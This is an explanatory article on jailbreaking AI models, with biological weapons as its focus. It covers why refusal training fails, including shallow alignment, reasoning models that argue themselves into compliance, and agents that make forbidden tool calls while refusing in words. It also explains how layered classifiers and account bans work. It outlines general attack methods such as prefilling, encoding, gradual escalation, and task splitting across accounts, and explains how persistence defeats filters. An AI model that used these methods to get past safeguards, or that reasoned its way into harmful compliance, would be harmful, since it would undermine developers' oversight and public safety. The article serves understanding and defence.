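# Jailbreaking AI systems for help with biological weapons and other prohibited tasks, and whether jailbreaks can spread between systems

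## What is an AI jailbreak?

An AI jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and obtains help the developer meant to block. Safeguards are all the measures a developer takes to prevent misuse, from training the model to refuse certain requests to monitoring accounts for suspicious patterns. Developers block help with many subjects. In cybersecurity, for example, the US company Anthropic published a list of prohibited uses for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, that includes writing ransomware and sabotaging power and water systems. Biological weapons are among the subjects developers guard most heavily.

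The term "jailbreak" is older than chatbots. In Unix-like operating systems, a "jail" confined a program to the files an administrator let it access, and breaking out gave access to the rest. iPhone owners gave the term its modern sense when they removed Apple's restrictions to install software Apple had not approved, and owners of game consoles soon did the same. A phone jailbreak alters the device's software, whereas a chatbot jailbreak usually consists only of text, entered the same way as any other question.

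### How a chat model produces an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it calculates which token is likely to come next. The software adds a token to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer version until the answer is complete. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in the centre's blog post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that the model is "simply predicting the most likely next token from the text so far".

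The model's predictions depend on its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that set how strongly the nodes of its network influence one another. Training determines these numbers in two main stages, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In pre-training, developers run the model through billions or trillions of examples, many of them text from the internet, and it learns a broad range of information, including biology. In post-training, they shape how it behaves. One common method is reinforcement learning, which makes the outputs developers want more likely by rewarding them and penalising unwanted ones.

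Refusal training is post-training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. After enough examples, the model becomes likely to refuse a request for help with a weapon. However, most of the knowledge from pre-training remains in the weights, so an attacker can still try to extract it.

The system prompt and safety classifiers are two further layers, both outside the model's weights. The system prompt is text that the company running an application places ahead of the user's message to instruct the model, for example that it is a financial assistant and should keep its answers short. A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. In a product with all of these layers, a classifier checks the question, the model responds, and a classifier checks the answer. A jailbreak has to get through every layer the product has.

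### What a jailbreak is not

Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, although people often use the terms interchangeably. In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer's rules. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material a model reads, so that it follows someone other than its user or developer. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One applicant hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may comply, although the applicant has never had access to the recruiter's system. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, points out in its catalogue of attacks on AI that in cases like this the attacker is an outsider and the user is often the person harmed.

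Prompt injection matters most for agents, which are models that act through tools such as a browser, a code runner or messages to other systems. Software feeds the result of each action back to the model as new text, so malicious instructions on a web page can change what the agent does next.

The terminology is still contested. Willison (2024), a software developer who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, complained that people keep using it when they mean jailbreaking. Under Willison's test, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from somebody else. An earlier edition of NIST's catalogue filed jailbreaking under prompt injection, which Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called a misclassification. The current edition defines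 a jailbreak as an attack by the system's main user to get around restrictions on the model's output. The two can occur together, because text that an outsider plants in a web page may contain a jailbreak.

Retraining a downloaded model is different from using prompts to get around its refusals. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter without the developer's supervision. A modest amount of further training can remove its refusals altogether, so its owner doesn't need such prompts. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that researchers had removed the refusals from models by Meta and Google within minutes, on consumer hardware. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says such models "come with no undo button", since a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Changes to the weights are mainly a threat to open-weight models.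 *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) treats them as a threat to those models only, because users of closed models cannot reach the weights. However, NIST notes that some developers also sell a service for fine-tuning, or further training, a model, which gives customers limited control over its parameters.

Some definitions of jailbreaking include retraining. *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry by MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, covers both prompting and modifying a model's weights. Separating the two is more useful because their results differ so much. A prompt has to get past the developer's current defences each time someone uses it, whereas a retrained copy stays without refusals for everyone who obtains it and runs without the developer's classifiers or account monitoring.

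A jailbreak gets answers from a model while its parameters stay on the developer's servers. Stealing the model is different. Someone who steals a closed model's weights has roughly what the owner of an open-weight model has, and can retrain the model in private. The obvious way to steal weights is to break into the developer's computers. A slower method, called model extraction, is to send the model many specially designed queries and work out facts about its parameters from the replies. NIST describes one such attack on commercial language models, which recovered a single layer of the network.

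Finally, a person can get dangerous help without a jailbreak by asking a question that the safeguards allow. A model that explains how vaccines work or how to repair faulty code gives the same explanation to everyone, and a few of those people may mean harm. Such requests can be very hard to tell apart from jailbreaks. In June 2026, a reported jailbreak of Fable 5 led to a US government order and the model's withdrawal for nearly three weeks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. A commenter quoted by Willison (2026) argued that the prompts had worked because they were ordinary defensive requests, and that no developer could remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

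Anthropic had an obvious interest in the milder reading, but its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), concedes that the technique elicited behaviour the safeguards were supposed to block, and that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. That makes the technique a jailbreak by the usual definition, though a minor one, since every other model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

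### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

The main issue in the Fable 5 case was how much a jailbreak unlocks. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour and little else. For example, it might work only for questions about a single type of software flaw. A universal jailbreak is one reusable technique that unlocks most harmful requests in a whole domain, so a user could apply it to almost any forbidden question in biology and get an answer.

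Breadth matters because serious harm usually takes many steps. Someone with a universal jailbreak can get help at every step, while someone with a narrow one has to find another technique whenever the problem changes, and each failed attempt is another chance for the developer's monitoring to detect them. Anthropic also defines an even milder category, the minor jailbreak, which works only on requests that the company's classifiers block as a precaution and that are probably harmless.

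A "universal" jailbreak can open up a whole domain of prohibited requests on one company's model and still fail completely on another's. NIST calls a jailbreak that works across models "transferable". Testers also use "universal" in slightly different ways. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, applies the term to techniques that override safeguards across a range of categories of harmful request.

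SecurityWeek reported that soon after the release of Fable 5, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" it and extracted useful information on cybersecurity and chemistry. Anthropic said that month that no tester had found a universal jailbreak and that the results people had shown it were harmless or minor. Both claims could be true, since a jailbreak can draw out a few sensitive answers without unlocking a whole domain. Such answers may also be less useful than they look. AISI cautions that its measure of success, whether a model complies with a forbidden request, does not capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

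### Dual use, uplift and biological weapons

Developers could avoid much of this trouble by blocking every question that touches a dangerous subject, but they would also block a great deal of legitimate work. Most of the knowledge involved is dual use, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A security team looks for flaws in its own software to repair them, but an intruder could use the same flaws to break in. Research into how viruses infect cells leads to vaccines, and some of it could also help a person trying to make a weapon.

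How much a jailbreak matters depends on its uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools and information they could get. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month and no other tool could have, the uplift would have been large. A jailbroken model that produces the same output today gives no uplift, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. Uplift also depends on reliability. If a model gives ten answers and it takes an expert to tell which two are right, a novice gains much less than the list suggests.

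The same comparison applies to biology, where the usual baseline is internet access. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which one group planned how to acquire a hypothetical weapon using only basic internet resources. A second group also had a Claude model without its safeguards, and biodefence experts graded both sets of plans.

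Anthropic gives two reasons for singling out biological weapons. The first is the scale of the possible harm, since the effects of most weapons stay near the target, whereas a virus can spread from person to person far beyond it. The second is that biotechnology has become cheaper and more standardised, which has lowered some of the material obstacles that incidentally protected the public. As those obstacles shrink, lack of know-how becomes a larger share of what still stops an attacker, and a model can supply know-how. Unlike a website, a sufficiently good model can also answer questions when an experiment goes wrong.

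None of this establishes that an attack is likely. Anthropic considers the danger a low-probability, high-impact scenario and acknowledges that its staff disagree about the size of the risk. Still, every safety framework that leading AI developers had published by July 2025 mentioned biological risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers released new models with extra safeguards during 2025 because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

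### What a jailbreak leaves unchanged

A session is one conversation or task run, with its own text history, separate from other users' sessions. A popular model runs a huge number of sessions at once, all with the same weights, and its output in each depends on that session's text. A jailbreak is part of that text. It makes a forbidden answer the likely continuation in that session but doesn't change the weights. NIST's catalogue makes the same distinction when it classifies attackers by what they control. A jailbreak needs only "query access", the ability to send the model messages, while removing refusals by fine-tuning needs "model control", the ability to modify its parameters.

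If the attacker opens a new conversation without the jailbreak, the model returns to its usual behaviour. The ordinary safeguards still apply to another customer who asks the same forbidden question at the same moment.

The exceptions all involve text that is kept after its session ends. Some products store notes about a user and bring them into that user's later conversations. Developers may also use collected conversations in a later round of training. The clearest case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and updated in real time from what users wrote. According to NIST, users corrupted it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. Today's large models mostly learn in separate training runs, so a conversation doesn't usually change their weights immediately.

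A jailbreak in one session therefore does not normally affect a model's other users, but the text of the jailbreak can spread. One person can publish a technique, and thousands of others can paste it into their own sessions, perhaps with models from several companies. Text that worked on one agent may also reach another without any person copying it, because one agent's output can become another's input. The text still has to work on the receiving model, which has its own weights and safeguards.

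## Why can a model that was trained to refuse still be made to help?

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in a model's weights, so rewording the request, starting the reply in an unusual way or giving the model tools can make harmful answers likely again. Researchers have traced this to several features of training. The most direct evidence comes from open-weight models, because anyone can inspect their internal calculations. Outsiders have to infer the causes in closed models from how those models behave.

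### The conflict between helping and refusing

The standard explanation comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), who proposed two causes in *Jailbroken*, one of which they called competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. These aims are compatible on most questions, but a jailbreak can make them conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or writing an improbable continuation. Training also discourages both of those, so the model sometimes complies with the dangerous request.

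Putting more weight on refusal has drawbacks. When OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4, its method penalised the model for drifting far from the pre-trained version. Safety therefore had to be balanced against staying close to that version from the start. Heavier refusal training can also make a model refuse legitimate requests. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, but it also refused a harmless question in the same role-play settings.

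This did not protect Claude from other kinds of attack either. The team took 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests and sent them to Claude v1.3 and GPT-4. When asked plainly, Claude complied with none of them and GPT-4 with about 3%. The team then tried 28 attacks, and each model answered every request under at least one of them. Both models are long out of date, and the team counted any on-topic answer as a success, whether or not it was accurate.

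The explanation has lasted better than the figures. Nearly two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called it a prominent hypothesis, but noted that nobody fully understood why safeguards fail under particular attacks.

### Requests in forms that refusal training missed

Wei and colleagues called the other cause mismatched generalisation. A model learns many languages, codes and formats from its pre-training text, while refusal training uses a much smaller and less varied set of examples. The model may therefore understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form.

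More capable models can be easier to jailbreak. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker OpenAI model, mostly couldn't read requests in one of the encodings the team tried, so the attack failed. GPT-4 could read them and complied with about a third. A simple filter can't recognise a threat in a message it can't read. The team concluded that larger models and more data would not fix the problem by themselves, and that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect.

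*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) reports a small later test that supports the same conclusion. The researchers attacked gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had trained to reason about safety before answering. One well-known technique succeeded in one of seven categories of harmful request when used alone, and in five when combined with another technique. The researchers infer that refusal training had covered the techniques separately but not together, and developers can't train against every combination because the number grows exponentially. This is weak evidence because the test used only one model and ten prompts per category. The test also can't distinguish that explanation from the researchers' further suggestion that the combination overloads the model's reasoning.

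### Refusals that depend on the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) identified another weakness, which they named shallow safety alignment. They compared safety-trained models with their pre-trained versions, token by token, on harmful answers. The two versions gave very different probabilities to the first few tokens and similar ones to the rest, so refusal training had mostly changed how an answer begins.

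Given 330 harmful instructions, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its replies with one of two stock refusal phrases. Most of the effect of its refusal training came from a few opening words like these. When researchers made the pre-trained version of Llama-2, which had no refusal training, begin its replies with a refusal, the share of harmful answers fell from 69% to as little as 2%, because text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. Conversely, once the first tokens of a reply commit a safety-trained model to helping, the chance of a harmful answer rises from almost zero to over 50%.

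Example answers and reinforcement learning both encourage this shortcut. People who write example answers don't start giving dangerous instructions and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model earns rewards for its own answers. Once nearly all of those begin with a refusal, it is rarely penalized for what it would write after a harmful opening.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical account of why safety training mostly affects the opening of a reply. Suppose that after the first few words of a refusal, the model already gives each following token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small. The paper proves that the gradient of the model's predictions for those later tokens, which governs how much a training step can change them, is then smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant. As ε shrinks,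 training has less effect on the later tokens and so mainly changes the opening. The proof describes an idealised case, because real text is less predictable. In the two Llama models measured, the probability of the next token rose after the opening, but only to around 0.5. The tendency to stay consistent with earlier text also applies throughout a reply. If harmful text appears partway through a refusal, the model may continue that instead, so securing the first sentence isn't enough.

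Newer models share the weakness to varying degrees. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested whether models still refused when their replies already contained part of a harmful answer. With 25 tokens of that answer present, refusal rates fell from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 continued refusing after longer partial answers, but its refusal rate was below 25% after 100 tokens. Deeper training had delayed the failure but not prevented it. Even so, a simple classifier could distinguish harmful from harmless text with over 99.5% accuracy by reading the open-weight models' internal states at special markers in the reply.

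Developers can train a model to keep refusing further into an answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training method suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead trains the model to assess the request and commit to a decision before it writes the reply.

### Reasoning that ends in compliance

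Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which should help them consider a request before they reply. Yong and Bach (2025) found that this reasoning can undo a refusal. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, they tested open-weight models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Phi-4 families, among others. Developers had given these models extra reasoning training on harmless material such as mathematics, science and code. The models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests before that training and to 60% to 95% afterwards, with no jailbreak in the prompt.

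Between 20% and 60% of the successes involved what Yong and Bach call self-jailbreaking, in which the model's written reasoning includes an argument for complying. For example, the model might assume that the user had a legitimate purpose, although nothing in the request suggested one. In more than 85% of these cases, the reasoning still correctly identified the request as harmful. When asked directly to classify the requests, the models labelled 95% to 99% of them as unsafe.

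To test whether the arguments mattered, the researchers studied 102 cases from one model, s1.1-7B. They had the model replace each self-jailbreaking sentence with a different one and tracked two patterns in its internal activity, one linked to compliance and the other to perceived harm. The original sentences raised the compliance pattern and lowered the harm pattern, while the replacements changed neither much. So the arguments do push this model towards complying, but they don't explain every unsafe answer, since many came without one.

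As a remedy, the researchers mixed only 50 examples of reasoning about safety into the training data. The retrained model refused over 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability. About 37% of its safe answers still contained a self-jailbreaking argument, but the model refused anyway. The finding matters most for open-weight models that somebody has retrained for reasoning without including such examples. OpenAI did include reasoning about safety when it trained gpt-oss.

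### Projects made of harmless steps

A model can also help with a dangerous project when its refusals work as intended, because each request looks harmless on its own. A large project breaks down into background reading, calculations and troubleshooting, much of it dual use. If a user spreads the questions over several sessions or several companies' products, no model receives the whole project at once.

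Shida and colleagues point out that defences which check one message at a time struggle with conversations that escalate gradually, since each message looks harmless on its own. The same problem arises when agents take actions. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) cite an experiment in which individually harmless tool calls added up to harmful sequences in over 90% of attempts. Training models to refuse every step that could be part of such a sequence would block too much legitimate work.

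Most types of attack exploit one or more of these weaknesses. Assigning the model a role or restricting the form of its answer makes following instructions conflict with refusing. Encoding, translation and other disguises exploit gaps in refusal training. Attacks that control the start of a reply, and many computer-optimised strings of text, exploit shallow refusals. Gradual escalation spreads a request over several turns. Adaptive attacks revise the request after each failure, while the simplest attack just repeats it.

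### Why agents refuse less

A model acting as an agent often carries out requests it would refuse in a chat. In *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) gave leading models simulated tools and 110 openly malicious tasks, including fraud and harassment. Many models complied with a large number of the tasks without any jailbreak. Cartagena and Teixeira cite a browser agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that pursued 98 of 100 harmful tasks after people reworded the prompts, although the model refused the same requests in chat.

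Partly, this is because developers have mostly taught models to refuse in words, and a tool call is a different kind of output. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and all six sometimes refused in words while making the forbidden tool call. This still happened 219 times in several thousand runs where the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) took harmful requests that five open-weight models had refused in chat and sent matching versions with tools available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the matching versions led to an unsafe tool call.

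The format in which an agent receives its tools also seems to matter. Software normally describes each tool to the model in a structured, code-like form. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests in chat but only 3% of the same requests as an agent. In all three models they examined, an internal signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones was weaker in the agent setting. Rewriting the tool descriptions as plain text restored at least half of the lost separation. Keeping the structure but replacing the words with nonsense restored little, and longer text alone could not explain the loss. The researchers suggest that training on tool use may teach a model to associate the structured format with carrying out tasks.

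But a weaker signal can't be the whole explanation. When Gupta and colleagues restored the signal to its chat level, between 13% and 90% of unsafe tool calls disappeared, depending on the model, mostly because the model stopped using tools rather than using them safely.

Text that an agent reads can also weaken its refusals. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026), the probability that Qwen-2.5-7B would begin its response with a refusal fell from 0.83 to 0.18 when the model read a web page on the subject of the request, but only to 0.77 when it read an off-topic page of the same length.

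The size of the effect depends heavily on the system. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) compared four GPT models with and without a "harness", the software that gives an agent its instructions and tools. They sent 50 harmful chemistry requests, three times each. Without a harness, GPT-5.2 complied at least once with 2% of the requests. The figure was 72% in one harness and still 2% in another. The newer GPT-6-Luna became no more compliant with direct requests in any of the five harnesses, but under an adaptive attack its compliance rose from 2% without a harness to between 8% and 30% with one. Lee and colleagues have not yet separated the effects of the instructions, the tools and the repeated calls to the model.

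*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) makes a more basic objection to relying on refusals. Whether moving money or deleting a record is harmful depends on what the user has authorised, and the text the model receives doesn't contain that information. The paper therefore recommends limiting an agent's permissions from outside the model. The argument is convincing for routine actions that are harmful only without permission, but it explains less about *AgentHarm*, where the tasks were obviously malicious.

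### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A low success rate protects less than it seems to, because an attacker can keep trying. The software that runs a model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

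1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. That chance reaches 50% after 69 tries and 95% after about 300. If the developer cuts the chance per try to 0.1%, the attacker needs about ten times as many tries for the same odds, which is tedious by hand but easy to automate.

Projects with several steps are harder, since the attacker has to succeed at each one. If each try has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who makes 100 tries per step has a 63% chance of succeeding at any given step, but about a 1% chance of getting through ten. With 500 tries per step, the chance of getting through all ten is about 94%. These figures assume that the attacker can recognise a correct answer, which a novice often can't.

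In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked the formula against data on 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance of success rose with repeated tries as the formula predicts.

The formula holds only when the tries are independent. If the software always picks the most likely token, the same text gets essentially the same answer every time, so 100 tries are no more likely to work than one. A classifier that consistently blocks the request has a similar effect, and an account ban ends the attempts. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts.

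The formula also overstates the benefit of trying again when it uses an average over requests that differ in difficulty. If one request in a hundred always works and the others never do, the average success rate is 1% on the first try and still 1% after 100 tries, but the formula gives 63%. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), one attack on a Llama model succeeded 49.9% of the time on a single try. The formula would put success above 99% by the tenth try, but the measured rate after 100 tries was 95%. Some requests worked on nearly every try and others only rarely.

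Schaeffer and colleagues show that a small number of very resistant requests can make the average failure rate follow a power law, falling much more slowly than the formula implies. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the data follow a clean power law. Whichever curve fits best, testers need the success rate for each request, not only the average, to predict what a persistent attacker could obtain.

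## How do developers try to stop jailbreaks?

Developers layer several safeguards so that one can stop a request that gets past another. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) explains that no single safeguard covers every risk, so developers want layers that "fail independently of each other". Two independent layers that each miss 10% of dangerous requests together miss only 1%, but the second layer gives no extra protection against a trick that gets past both.

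### One request, layer by layer

If a user of Anthropic's app asks Claude Fable 5 for help making a virus more dangerous, the first safeguard is the model's training to refuse such requests. Some developers also remove dangerous material from the pre-training text, but much of that material has legitimate uses too, and a model may be able to use harmless sources to infer some of what was removed.

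An input classifier scores each request before the model answers, and the software blocks the request if the score is above a set threshold. The model may still refuse a request that passes. If it starts to answer, an output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic system that updates the output score at every token and cuts the answer off once the score gets too high. During testing, a software error let users see up to 128 more tokens after the cut-off, so developers have to test the surrounding software as well as the classifier.

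Fable 5 often sends a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, which is called fallback. At launch, that model was Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the app switches models automatically and tells the user. Companies that connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal by default but can turn fallback on. Fallback still gives harmless users a good answer, but limits attackers to the weaker model's help. Opus 4.8 also has an older, narrower set of bioweapons classifiers, which may block the request again.

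The next layer is software that monitors conversations after they end. It can use larger, slower classifiers because nobody is waiting for a reply, and it can look for patterns across many requests, which is the main defence against users who split a dangerous project into harmless-looking steps. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all business customers' traffic on the model for 30 days, partly to detect such attacks.

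Finally, the developer can ban the account. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but that total covers every kind of violation, so it is a poor measure of biological misuse. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. In September, it reported that it had disrupted several kinds of malicious operation since December 2025, including biological misuse, and had used what it learned to improve its safeguards.

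Safeguards work only on the traffic they cover. Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers did not run on 133 million conversations with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Developers also deliberately exempt some vetted users from certain classifiers.

### How bans change the odds

Bans make it much harder to succeed by trying again and again. Suppose each try has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of getting the account banned. Otherwise nothing happens and the attacker tries again. The chance of succeeding before a ban is:

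0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05) ≈ 17%

The same attacker would almost certainly succeed eventually if there were no bans. With bans, the attacker gets about 17 tries on average before either succeeding or losing the account. If the project needs ten separate successes from one account, the chance of getting them all falls to (1/6)^10, or about one in 60 million.

These figures depend on how hard it is to open another account. An attacker who can return after every ban has a 1 − (5/6)^n chance of succeeding at least once with n accounts. That chance passes 50% with four accounts and 90% with thirteen. The Frontier Model Forum lists identity checks among the safeguards developers have proposed, and notes that users can get around location-based blocks by disguising where they are.

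### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic trains its classifiers using a "constitution", a written set of rules about which content to allow or block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the research, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

Sharma and colleagues first listed categories of harmless and harmful content. For chemical weapons, the harmless list included high-school chemistry and common medicines, while the harmful one included buying or purifying restricted chemicals. They then had a language model without refusal training write many questions and answers in every category. They knew which category each example came from, so they didn't have to label the examples by hand.

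Next, the team made the examples more varied. They used software to translate the examples, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model to generate new attacks. This step covers the unusual forms that refusal training often misses. The team also added harmless questions written by contractors and trained language models on the whole collection to tell harmful from harmless text. The output classifier learned to predict, from the part of an answer written so far, whether the complete answer would be harmful.

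The developer chooses the blocking threshold separately. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate questions. To cover a new danger or permit a harmless subject, the developer can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain.

### The first tests

Anthropic tested an early version by red teaming, in which people try to break a system with its owner's permission. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that would make a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval roughly 3,200 to 7,400). They submitted 113 reports, but no technique got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

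That prototype was far too strict to sell because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version with a longer list of permitted content and tested it on machine-generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

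The system that withstood thousands of hours of human attack refused almost half of all traffic. A second, practical system had faced only automated attacks.

A public challenge in February 2025 came closer to a combined test. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get an AI system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was about 50. The challenge was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

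Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each layer contributed, using a sample of prompts from the first red-teaming programme. A model with no safeguards gave harmful answers to only about 16% of them, probably because participants had often changed what the questions meant. Refusal training reduced this only to 14%, while an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and input and output classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%.

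### AI Safety Level 3

Anthropic first launched a model with this kind of protection in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It did so under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of precautions in its safety policy for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established that Opus 4 could give that much help, but could not rule it out.

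ASL-3 has one set of measures against misuse and another against theft of the model's weights. At first, the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Their rules classed uses as prohibited, clearly acceptable, or possibly legitimate but relevant to a weapon. Anthropic was not trying to block every isolated fact that was easy to look up.

The other measures against misuse are meant to find jailbreaks that beat the classifiers. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a standing reward, or bug bounty, of up to $26,000 for outsiders who report a universal jailbreak. If a skilled person needs 50 hours to find one, the maximum reward comes to $520 an hour. Anthropic also pays specialist firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login credentials.

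Once Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it has a language model write many variations of it and retrains the classifier on them. To test this method, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red teaming into older and newer halves. Training on variations of the older half reduced the success rate of the newer half from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, although deploying it could take days. The false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

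This is good evidence that Anthropic can quickly fix a jailbreak when the next attack resembles it. However, both halves of the data came from the same programme, and the company expects some future attacks to require entirely new defences.

### The second generation

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request among harmless text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent by itself. Both tricks made the model less useful. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on a difficult science test, but 32% under one such jailbreak and 49% under another. The gap between 32% and 49% suggests that attackers could find techniques that reduce performance less.

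Anthropic's first remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It roughly halved the rate of serious jailbreaks but raised the cost of the safeguards by 50%. To save money, the team added a cheap first check that reads every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. Because the first check doesn't refuse anything itself, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

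The final system replaces the first check with a probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity. The probe costs almost nothing because the model has already produced that activity while writing its answer. If the probe finds an exchange suspicious, a separate classifier reads it too, and the system combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

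The two work well together because they tend to make different mistakes. During a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

| System | Cost of classifiers (first generation = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
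| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Red teamers made about 198,000 attempts to jailbreak the final system over about 1,736 hours. They found one serious jailbreak, after 30 hours, and no universal one. A jailbreak counted as serious if it got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

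Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its system adds about 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system. The evidence for better security is weaker than the evidence for this saving. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield between three and four serious jailbreaks on average, but would still yield one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The questions and rewards also changed between tests. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

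Anthropic's summary also reports 87% fewer refusals for the final system, relative to the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The drop is only about a third relative to the first-generation system tested in the same study as the final one. The two intermediate designs in that study refused slightly less often than the final system.

### Why rare threats produce so many false alarms

Even a very accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent people when real attackers are rare. Suppose 10 out of 100 million messages are dangerous. A classifier catches 95% of dangerous messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

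- True hits: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alarms: about 100,000,000 × 0.001 = 100,000

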